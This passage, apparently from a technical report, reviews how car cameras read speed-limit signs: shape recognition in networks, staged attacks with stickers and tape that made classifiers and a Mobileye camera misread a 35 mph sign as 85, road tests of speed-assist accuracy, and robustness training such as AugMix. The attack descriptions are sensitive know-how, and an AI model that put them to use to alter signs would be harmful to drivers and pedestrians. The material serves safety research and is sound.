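But Ullman and colleagues had used people's failures to decide where to stop cropping. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a BagNet choosing the crops and found a gap of 0.99 for the network. They defined the gap more strictly than Ullman and colleagues, comparing the smallest recognisable crop with the best of the smaller ones instead of the worst. The network's score was its probability for the correct class, while the human score was the share of people who answered correctly, so the network's 0.99 is not exactly comparable with the human 0.71. The result still removes the main support for the claim that only people show a sharp drop, because the network shows one too, at different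 crops.

If this applies to signs, mud covering slightly more of a sign could make it unreadable to a camera while a driver still reads it easily, or the reverse.

### From animals to digits

The 16 categories in the cue-conflict test include bears, bottles and trucks, but no digits or signs. A bear's surface texture helps to identify it. The 3 on a 35 sign and the 8 on an 85 sign are both black paint on a white background, so they normally can't be distinguished by texture. A classifier trained on signs has to use the shapes of the strokes, or some accidental cue such as the scenery behind the sign. A network with a low shape bias on animals could therefore still read intact digits very well, and CNNs did beat people on the German sign benchmark in 2011.

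A high shape bias would not necessarily protect a camera against tape either. Tape on a digit changes its shape, so a classifier that follows the visible strokes faithfully may be more likely to classify the sign as 85. Cue-conflict images do not test whether a viewer can ignore an added stroke, because they change the object's surface without adding parts to it. Kellman warned in the interview that a network might fail to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it, which is plausible, but his examples of shape recognition do not test this.

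The distinction between local and overall form is more relevant to signs. A classifier may tell a 3 from an 8 by a few pixels on the left, much as the BagNet relied on loose ends. The closed-outline network also failed on lines of a different width, which suggests that worn or faded strokes could cause errors even when every loop remains clearly open or closed. Both inferences are extrapolations from line drawings.

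To find which parts of a sign decide a classifier's answer, researchers could place the same strip of tape at many positions on a 35 sign and record where the answer changes. If the answer changes only when the tape fills a gap in the 3, the classifier is using the strokes that distinguish the digits. If tape near the rim also changes the answer, the classifier depends on something a driver would ignore.

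## Staged tests with altered signs, from research models to cars on sale

Since at least 2017, researchers have put altered road signs in front of cameras and recorded how the software classified them. The best-known early test used classifiers the researchers had trained themselves. Later tests used cars on sale, and the most recent cars were much harder to fool.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign to look like vandalism. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. LISA-CNN, a classifier they had trained on American signs, labelled the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, but classified the clean sign correctly every time. Other stickers, which looked like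 the graffiti words "love" and "hate", caused the same error in two thirds of the photographs.

The researchers then fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the first set of stickers, it labelled the sign as a speed limit of 45 in 84.8% of those frames. A second classifier, trained mainly on the German GTSRB images, labelled a stickered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 87.5% of frames.

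Neither classifier was a system used in cars. LISA-CNN was a small CNN that recognised only 17 kinds of sign and misclassified 9% of ordinary test images. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to it when they designed the stickers, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the share of images labelled as 45 fell to 70%, although LISA-CNN still misclassified 90%.

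The hand cropping led to a dispute. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the same photographs and videos through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which have to find the sign in the whole scene. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping keeps the sign at the same position and size in every image, whereas a detector's rectangle around the sign shifts from frame to frame, which could disrupt a carefully placed pattern. LISA-CNN also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so altering a few pixels had more effect.

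The critics claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked on the detector YOLO. Later in 2017, three of the critics published a paper that Wang and colleagues list among those that succeeded in hiding real signs from detectors. The dispute showed that the original stickers did not work on every kind of system, but it did not show that detectors were safe.

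Researchers still use LISA-CNN. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested it on Street View images of real signs, with the stickers added digitally. One or two plain black or white stickers, in the same position on each sign, made it misclassify every sign tested, sometimes with a score of 90% for the wrong class. A plain sticker resembles ordinary damage more than a designed pattern does, but LISA-CNN is so small and old that this result is weak evidence about modern cars.

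### Printed speed-limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, reported what they believed was the first successful test of this kind on a commercial system. They printed full-size speed-limit signs with changes in shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage, and set them up beside a test track in Israel. They then drove an unnamed production car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded its sign-recognition output.

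About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and each of those did so on almost every lap. Some made it display the wrong limit the researchers had intended. Others made the whole function freeze for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. They counted a freeze as a successful attack. If the car ignored a sign, they counted the attack as a failure, because they considered that a reasonable response to a suspicious sign.

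To choose signs for the track, the researchers showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen to a different classifier and kept the 100 or so that fooled it from more than 90% of viewing positions. They then picked the final signs by hand. The 40% therefore applies only to the most promising designs on one car. The test does show that signs designed without any knowledge of a car's software can make that software fail repeatedly.

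### Two inches of tape on a 35

The tape test on two Teslas comes closest to ordinary damage, because a strip of black tape has no special pattern and the researchers only had to choose where to put it. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the work, which took 18 months. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) The researchers began in the laboratory with a webcam and their own classifier. It still classified a sign correctly when they covered part of it or put stickers on it at random. Only certain combinations of colour, size and position caused an error.

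The researchers then tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both used the EyeQ3 camera system from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. The stickers from the laboratory made the system read a 35 mph sign as 85 almost at once, and the single strip of tape on the 3 had the same effect.

The strip often failed to produce the wrong limit, even in a position that the researchers knew could mislead the camera. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), McAfee tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various stickers. With the strip alone, the camera read 85 in 25 of 43 tries, or 58%. If the tries were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 43% and 72%.

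#### From the wrong number to the wrong speed

The displayed limit of 85 affected the car's speed only when the driver double-tapped a lever to turn on the cruise control, which then used that limit as its target. McAfee found that the cruise control did this after every misreading. In the demonstration, the car was rolling slowly when the driver turned on the cruise control. It accelerated hard, and the driver braked at about 50 mph.

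Stumpf points out that the cruise control also adjusted its speed to the vehicle in front, so the tape could not have made the car drive into stopped traffic. McAfee told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake. The company did not consider the fault a serious risk to motorists, according to Fortune (2020).

#### Which cars had the fault

Tesla fitted the EyeQ3 to cars from September 2014 to October 2016. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 of them were vulnerable, and owners could not easily upgrade to the later hardware. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and other makes used the same chip, in up to 5.7 million vehicles by his estimate. He found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on these vehicles, which may have misread the sign in the same way without passing the number to the cruise control. The Register gives a figure of over 40 million vehicles for the EyeQ3,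 but this probably includes other versions, because McAfee uses the same figure for Mobileye's cameras in general.

McAfee also tested the taped sign with a 2020 vehicle that had Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly. McAfee describes this testing as very limited. Its researchers had used their own classifier and the older camera to find where tape would cause a misreading, and tape in a different position might have caused the newer camera to misread the sign too. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed-limit signs when McAfee published its findings.

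#### How the makers replied

McAfee told Tesla about the fault on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither planned to fix the older system. Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle such signs. Tesla confirmed that it would not fix that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*.

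A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that a person could also misread the altered sign as 85. The company did not regard the test as an attack. It said that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, and that self-driving cars would check the camera's readings against other information, such as maps.

If Mobileye is right about people, the test does not show a difference between human and machine vision. McAfee's evidence on this point is informal. The company says that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but it does not say which number they read. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 without closing the gaps above and below it, so a driver with a clear view should still see a 3, though some drivers might not from a distance or at a glance. Researchers could settle this with a simple experiment, showing people the taped sign for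 a second, as small as it appeared when the camera misread it, and asking them for the number.

### Four recent cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues carried out the first large test on several current cars. They borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 versions of four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not say which four, to protect the manufacturers. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs, and three could recognise a 25 mph limit, so one could do both.

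The researchers tried to make the cars miss the signs entirely, rather than misread a 35 as an 85. They designed alterations using each of three published methods, including one from Eykholt and colleagues, with each of two research detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Each car drove past each version three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun. A version succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

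| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Car remembered the sign after it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on systems other than those used to design the alterations. Both successful versions hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three runs, so its stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable than many research models, even though the car came from a leading brand.

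A method's success rate on research models was a poor guide to whether it would work on cars. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest rate on research models, 18.9%, but produced one of the two alterations that worked on cars. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle.

None of the altered speed-limit signs fooled a car in 54 runs. Maps cannot explain this, because no map would have shown temporary signs on a car-park roof. The result is encouraging for cameras in recent cars, but each combination had only three runs. An alteration that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three about one time in 20.

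### Why one clear view can be enough

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs, described earlier, is a major reason for the low success rate, because a single clear view defeats an attempt to hide a sign. Suppose there are m moments at which the car could store a sign, and the alteration succeeds at each with probability p. If the moments are independent, the chances are:

hiding a real sign = pᵐ

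creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

An alteration that hides a sign 90% of the time at each of ten moments has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach. One that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of doing so at least once. Wang and colleagues assume two to five such moments at normal speeds. With five, the chance of hiding the sign is 59% and the chance of creating a false one is 41%.

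An average over the whole approach can also conceal a single weak point in an attack. In the researchers' tests of an altered stop sign on a research detector, the method from Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in nearly all frames from 20 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, they estimated only a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach.

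Memory alone cannot explain the results on the cars. Car 1 did not keep stop signs in memory, yet it displayed all six altered ones correctly. Car 2 did keep them in memory, and it was the only car the researchers fooled. Differences between the cars' software and the research detectors probably also matter.

#### When the moments are not independent

The calculation is correct only if the result at each moment is independent of the others. But the same alteration is on the sign throughout, and the light and background change little from one second to the next, so a camera that fails at one moment is more likely to fail at the next. In the extreme case, all ten results are the same. The chance of hiding the sign is then 90% instead of 35%, and the chance of creating a false one is 10% instead of 65%.

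The two successes on Car 2 suggest that its errors were either strongly linked from one moment to the next or almost certain at every moment. The runs began roughly 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph. If the car had one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the alteration had a 90% chance of preventing detection each time, the sign would go undetected on three full runs in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

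The slow speed also gave the car more chances to read each altered sign. At 35 mph, it would cover the same 50 metres in just over three seconds. If the car had one independent chance per second to read the sign, and the alteration prevented a reading 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden on 73% of approaches at 35 mph but on only 10% at 5 mph. The rooftop results may therefore understate how often the same signs would be missing from the display in traffic.

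#### What memory does to a misread number

For a 35 that looks like an 85, the effect of memory depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Wang and colleagues discuss this but did not test it. If the car keeps its first reading, it relies on a distant view in which the digits cover few pixels, and a brief error could last until the car passes the sign. If each new reading replaces the last, the car relies on its closest view and could correct an early mistake, but tape that fools the camera at close range would still produce the wrong limit.

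For ordinary damage, this design choice could matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. A faded 3 may be ambiguous at 50 metres but clear at 10. To find out how a particular car behaves, testers could show it an 85 from a distance, replace the sign with a 35 before the car arrives and record which limit the car displays.

### From a staged failure to a rate on the road

Staged tests cannot measure how often such damage occurs. In the tape test, one old camera misread the sign 58% of the time when a strip was in a harmful position. Estimating how many signs that camera would misread also requires knowing how many signs have a similar mark in a harmful position.

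Suppose 2% of 35 mph signs have a dark mark of about the right size, and 1% of those marks are where the tape was. The camera would then misread 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.58 of the signs, or about one in 8,600. If only 0.1% of the marks were there, the figure would be one in 86,000. These percentages are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. Other kinds of damage, such as fading, would add more misreadings.

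Testers could avoid the guesswork by collecting damaged signs that road crews have taken down, without selecting those that look likely to fool a camera. They could set the signs up on a track and drive several current cars past them at normal speed, in different weather and at night. They could also ask passengers to read each sign, which would give error rates for people and cameras on the same ordinary damage.

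## Measurements on public roads: how often cars show the wrong limit

Measuring how often cars show the wrong limit in ordinary use requires driving them on public roads, because staged tests only show what a camera can misread. In 2026, three new cars on British roads got between one in ten and one in four speed-limit changes wrong. That count includes errors from all causes, such as out-of-date maps and hidden signs, and damaged signs probably account for a minority.

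### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission's regulation sets three tests of whether a car identifies the speed limit correctly. In the first, testers put up at least three different speed-limit signs, including an electronic one, in places where the car's map does not show them. The car must display the right number within two seconds of passing each sign. The second test is similar but uses signs that change the limit without giving a new number, such as those that end a restriction.

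The third test is a drive of about 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

distance with the right limit / total distance × 100%

A car passes if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. It can therefore show the wrong limit for 40 km out of 400 and still pass. The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand.

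The total includes only stretches where the signs meet the regulation's conditions, so it appears to exclude stretches after a badly faded or overgrown sign. The car also does not have to account for limits that depend on the weather or time of day, and may instead show whichever limit applies most often. A sign counts as applicable if it covers at least one lane of the carriageway, so it is unclear whether showing the limit for a neighbouring lane would count as an error.

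If the limit a car determines is too low, the driver can get a warning while driving legally. A car that warns by sound must do so within six seconds if the driver is slightly above the car's limit, and within three seconds if the driver is 30% above it. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

Manufacturers must keep the system this accurate for 14 years. If it relies on a map, they must offer an update at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A temporary limit at roadworks could start and end between two yearly updates, so the car depends on its camera to read those signs.

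### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers, published results for three cars in June 2026. *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the testers drove just over 4,500 miles in three weeks. They scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and by the share of limit changes it displayed correctly.

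| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct by change of limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39 | 90.3 |

All three scored above the EU's 90% threshold by distance, the MG only narrowly. Thatcham considers even the BMW's error rate of about one change in ten too high for drivers to accept (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). It warns that drivers who lose confidence in the system will switch it off, and that a wrong limit can make a car brake or accelerate sharply if its cruise control follows the displayed number.

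#### Why the two scores differ

Suppose the limit changes 20 times on a 100 km route. A car misses five of the changes and shows the wrong limit for 1.5 km each time. It gets only 75% of the changes right, but because it is wrong for just 7.5 km in total, it scores 92.5% by distance and passes.

If every wrong stretch begins at a change of limit, the two error rates are related as follows:

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of a wrong stretch / average distance between changes)

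In the example, this is 25% × (1.5 / 5), or 7.5%. The same formula estimates how long the errors lasted in Thatcham's test. The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes, so its average wrong stretch was about a third as long as the average distance between changes. The ratio was about a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The MG made more errors than either car, and its errors lasted longer on average. These ratios are approximate because a car can also pick up a false limit between changes.

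Short zones have little effect on the distance score. A car that misses a 500-metre zone outside a school on a 100 km route loses half a percentage point, even though the low limit matters a great deal there. The event score counts an error that lasts 300 metres the same as one that lasts 10 km, and a 40 shown as 30 the same as a 30 shown as 60. A regulator would learn most from both scores, together with the size and direction of each error.

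The differences between the three cars are probably too large to be chance. If each car covered 1,500 miles and the limit changed every three miles, each score would be based on 500 changes, and the margin of error for the MG would be about four percentage points. But three cars cannot represent the whole market. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that, according to Thatcham, these cars' systems are representative of 10% of those in new cars.

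Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, had already judged the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series (which includes the i5) "adequate". It drives each car for 60 miles on mixed roads and also tests it on a track. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP is switching to drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, which should expose each car to far more speed-limit changes.

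#### How many of the errors were misreadings

Autocar's headline summary describes the errors as misreadings, but Thatcham's score also counts changes that a car missed altogether. Neither Awan nor Autocar breaks the errors down by cause. Thatcham says that manufacturers could improve accuracy through better camera recognition, map data and ways of combining the two, which suggests that it does not blame the camera alone.

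One group of errors probably came from the cameras. All three cars sometimes displayed 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which are not legal limits on British public roads, so these numbers are unlikely to have come from a map. The cameras may still have read them correctly, since car parks and private sites often post limits of 5 or 10 mph, and the car that showed 100 in Prague had read a real number on a bus.

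Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, wants cars to discard any reading that is not a recognised limit in the country. This would be simple and would remove the strangest errors. It would not help when a car shows 50 on a 30 mph road, because 50 is also a recognised limit.

### When the car reads the sign but shows another limit

A test in Belgium found errors that better sign reading would not have prevented. In July 2026, the group Johanna.be drove a Tesla for about 400 km over three days using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. The car's screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed the limit as 50 km/h, according to the Reuters report *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). The car exceeded the limit on most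 of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h.

Johanna.be campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, so it has an interest in the outcome, and Reuters does not say how often the display was wrong. But the group also reported that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists. The screen is also fairly direct evidence, since it showed both the sign and the wrong limit.

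The software may have used a map that gave 50 for those streets, or a general rule that the limit in towns is 50. It may also have stopped applying the signs too soon. In Belgium, an ordinary limit ends at the next junction, while a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. A car that treated a zone sign as an ordinary one would show 50 again after the first side street. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations, and none of them involves mistaking a 3 for a 5.

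The average speed of 44 km/h is weaker evidence of a wrong limit. At the time, drivers could let the system exceed the limit it had recognised by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A car that had correctly recognised the limit could therefore have driven at almost the same speed. Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but in a study published in September 2026 it had stated that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them.

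#### What the authorities did

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 1,000 test runs of its own, which it describes in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* reports that Flanders then approved it after a local test, which was shortened because Flanders had access to the Dutch data. EVwire lists the detection of built-up areas, supplementary signs and temporary signs at roadworks among the things the 5,000 km Belgian test was meant to examine. The Flemish authorities had therefore identified this kind of problem before Johanna.be's drive.

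Johanna.be sent its findings to both authorities and asked them to reassess their approvals. RDW told Reuters it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that any conclusion required a thorough evaluation. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said the driver remained fully responsible.

Regulators then dealt mainly with deliberate speeding. In September, the European Transport Safety Council urged the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions, including the adjustable margin above the limit (ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026)). On 3 November, RDW approved changes Tesla had requested. The maximum margin fell from 50% to 10% and now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving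 in Europe.

According to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, the new margin is still based on the limit the car has recognised. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, a 10% margin allows 55 km/h. This is less harmful than the 75 km/h the old margin would have allowed, but the car is still using the wrong limit.

RDW later approved a further update, which requires the driver to confirm any maximum speed above the displayed limit and makes the on-screen sign pulse red when the car is speeding (UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*). These safeguards also seem to depend on the car having the right limit. By the time of that update, ten other countries had recognised the Dutch approval. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said that EU member states might vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

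### Other causes of a wrong limit

Some speed limits, such as those in school zones, apply only at certain times. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) used Tesla's FSD on Australian roads for 100 days and had to intervene more than 90% of the time at such limits. The car once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening. It had evidently detected the number but not the hours when it applied. A car could make the same mistake and still pass the EU test, because the regulation does not require cars to account for the time of day.

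National rules about where a limit ends cause further errors. In the Czech Republic, a limit ends at the next junction, while in Germany and Austria it does not. A car can use map data to detect that it has passed a junction, but carmakers do not ask for this function, according to Auto.cz. Czech drivers therefore get warnings for exceeding limits that have already ended.

Outdated software can also cause errors. Journalists at Auto.cz drove a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 on a stretch of Czech motorway with a 150 km/h limit, and neither car showed it. Czech law had previously allowed no more than 130 km/h, and the cars did not have the latest data. In Sweden, a camera classified the running figures on a redesigned sign warning of children as roadworks until engineers added the new design. The Swedish case is a true recognition error, caused by a difference between the training images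 and the road, but the sign was new and in good condition.

Roman Budský, a Czech road-safety expert, told Auto.cz that cars also have trouble with bent, defaced or covered signs. According to the article, damaged or overgrown signs are a problem for drivers too. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, warns that recognition may fail if something covers the sign or the sensor. But on the Prague test drive, Valeo's system correctly read a slightly bent 20 sign with a badly faded red rim. The digits were presumably still clear, so this single success is weak evidence that the system can read signs with damaged digits.

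### How much damaged signs could explain

None of these sources compares reading rates for damaged and intact signs, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of the MG's errors that damage could explain. In the North Carolina field study, about 2.37% of signs were damaged each year. If crews took two years on average to replace them, about 4.7% would be damaged at any one time. If British signs were in the same state, each change of limit depended on one sign, and the MG failed at every damaged sign, damage would explain 4.7 percentage points of the MG's 25.7% error rate, or less than a fifth of its errors.

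The same calculation gives an upper limit of almost half of the BMW's errors, so damage could matter more in the better systems. The actual share should be lower for both cars, because cameras read many damaged signs correctly, British roads often have a sign on each side where the limit changes, and a map can supply the number. But the North Carolina figure may leave out gradual fading and signs behind branches. The two years is also an assumption, and if crews took four, the upper limits would double.

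To replace this estimate with a measurement, testers would need to photograph every sign on the route, grade its condition and record the camera's reading separately from the limit on the display. Manufacturers could do this on a large scale, but the EU does not require them to. They must report how much drivers use ISA and how often drivers override it, but not how often it shows the wrong limit.

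The road tests also lack a human baseline. Thatcham compared its cars' readings with the legal limit, not with drivers' own readings of the limit. The nearest figure comes from the Swedish study of 1966, in which about 78% of stopped drivers could name the speed-limit sign they had just passed. That is close to the MG's 74.3% and below the scores of the other two cars, but the comparison is poor because the drivers had to remember the sign, whereas a car keeps the limit on display and may also have a map.

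A fairer test would have drivers state the current limit at random moments on the same route, without seeing the car's display. It would also need to score damaged and intact signs separately, because people could do worse than the BMW overall and still read the damaged ones better.

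## Training experiments: altered images, more images and a staged start

If a camera misreads taped or faded signs because nearly all its training images were clean, changing the training images should help. Researchers have added altered copies of the images, collected far more photographs, and started training with blurred images that gradually sharpen. The best-documented experiments used photographs of animals and objects, so conclusions about road signs are partly inference.

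### A common test for degraded images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard way to compare remedies. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs. Three add random noise, four blur the image, four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight, and four are digital faults such as low contrast and heavy compression. Low contrast is a rough match for fading, but nothing in the set resembles tape or graffiti. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a network handles unfamiliar damage.

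The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. For each corruption c:

CE_c = (sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's) × 100

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a network's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy photographs as the fog thickens. These rates add up to 250. If AlexNet's add up to 380, the network's corruption error for fog is 250 / 380 × 100, or about 66. If its corruption error for snow is 80, the mean of the two is 73.

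A normally trained ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on degraded images. But it also made far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% compared with 43.5%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a second score from the rise in errors between clean and degraded images. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Several years of progress had reduced networks' total errors but had not made them better at coping with a loss of image quality.

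Some gains required no new kind of training image. Replacing ResNet-50 with a related design, ResNeXt-50, lowered the mCE to 68.2, and a larger version of that design lowered it to 62.2. Evening out the contrast in each part of the image before classification lowered ResNet-50's mCE only slightly, to 74.5, but this takes little computation and might suit faded signs.

### Erasing patches

Cutout is one of the simplest kinds of data augmentation. Each time the training program uses an image, it blanks out a square at a random position and keeps the original label. A network that relies on one small part of the object will make errors whenever the square covers that part, so it can reduce its loss by learning to use other parts too.

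In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested Cutout on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, both clean and with the 15 corruptions used in ImageNet-C. Cutout reduced the average error rate across four networks from 5.4% to 4.9% on clean photographs but increased it from 29.0% to 30.2% on corrupted ones. Training with missing patches evidently did not prepare the networks for noise, blur or bad weather. But none of the 15 corruptions blanks out a solid patch, so the experiment does not test the kind of damage that Cutout imitates.

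Erasing is also particularly risky with digits. A 3 and an 8 differ mainly on the left, so a square over that side can make the digit impossible to identify. The image is still labelled 35 or 85, so training rewards the network for a confident guess. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar problem with colour changes, which can make one species of bird look like another. Anyone who uses augmentation on signs has to check that a person could still read the altered image.

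### Mixing altered copies

AugMix, a method proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, makes three altered versions of a photograph. To make each version, it applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels. It then blends the three versions using random weights that add up to one, and blends the result with the original.

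Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in the three altered versions. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.14, or 0.42. If the original then counts for 60% of the final image, the pixel's final brightness is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.65. Several strong operations in a row can make a photograph unrecognisable, and blending prevents much of this damage while keeping the images varied. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded noise, blur and any operation that overlapped with the test corruptions.

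#### The consistency term

The program makes two such blends for every photograph, and the network assigns a share to each class for the original and both blends. The loss has two parts:

loss = L(p_orig, y) + λ × JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2)

The first part is the usual loss on the original photograph. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of shares disagree. If M is their average, then

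JS = ⅓ × (KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p_1‖M] + KL[p_2‖M])

where KL[p‖M] is the sum over classes of p × ln(p / M). Consider a sign classifier with only two classes, 35 and 85. It gives 35 a share of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on the first blend and 0.4 on the second. The average is 0.7, the three KL values are about 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and JS is about 0.11. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which describes using the same term with other network designs. The penalty for disagreement is therefore about 1.34, while the ordinary loss on the original is only 0.11. The network can reduce its loss far more by making its three answers agree than by becoming surer about the clean sign.

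If the three answers are identical, the penalty is zero even when they are all wrong. Only the first part of the loss uses the correct label.

#### What AugMix achieved

On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, AugMix reduced the average error rate of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%, without making the networks less accurate on clean photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested its components in different combinations on one network, whose error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training. Random chains of operations alone reduced it to 17.0%. Adding the consistency term to the chains reduced it to 14.7%, adding blending instead reduced it to 13.1%, and adding both reduced it to 11.2%. The variety that the random chains gave the altered images therefore accounted for well over half of the improvement.

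On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a lower starting mCE, 76.7, for the same design, so details of ordinary training can shift the result by several points. Adding restyled photographs to AugMix lowered the mCE further, to about 65, but raised errors on clean photographs from 22.4% to 25.2%. AugMix helped most with low contrast, where the corruption error fell from 79 to 58, and with motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66. The error for snow fell only from 86 to 75.

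AugMix also made answers steadier. Hendrycks and Dietterich had made short clips in which a photograph changes very slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a network changed its answer. In clips where the image gradually changed size, as a sign does when a car approaches, a ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time, or four or five times in a 30-frame clip. Many of these changes may have been between similar classes among ImageNet's 1,000, such as two breeds of dog, so a classifier with 40 kinds of sign might be steadier. Averaged over ten kinds of change, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's rate of switching from 57.2% of AlexNet's rate to 37.4%. Fewer switches should make a vote over several frames more reliable, if the steady answer is correct.

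### Whether the gains extend to other damage

AugMix greatly improves performance on motion-blurred images, even though it doesn't apply blur to its training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Shifting a photograph sideways and blending the copies produces an image that looks much like motion blur. In their experiments, networks trained on blended geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes did no better. The training set therefore still contained images resembling the test corruptions, although those corruptions had been excluded by name.

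To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed photographs through a trained network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in its last internal layer. Two alterations count as similar if they change this layer in similar ways. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

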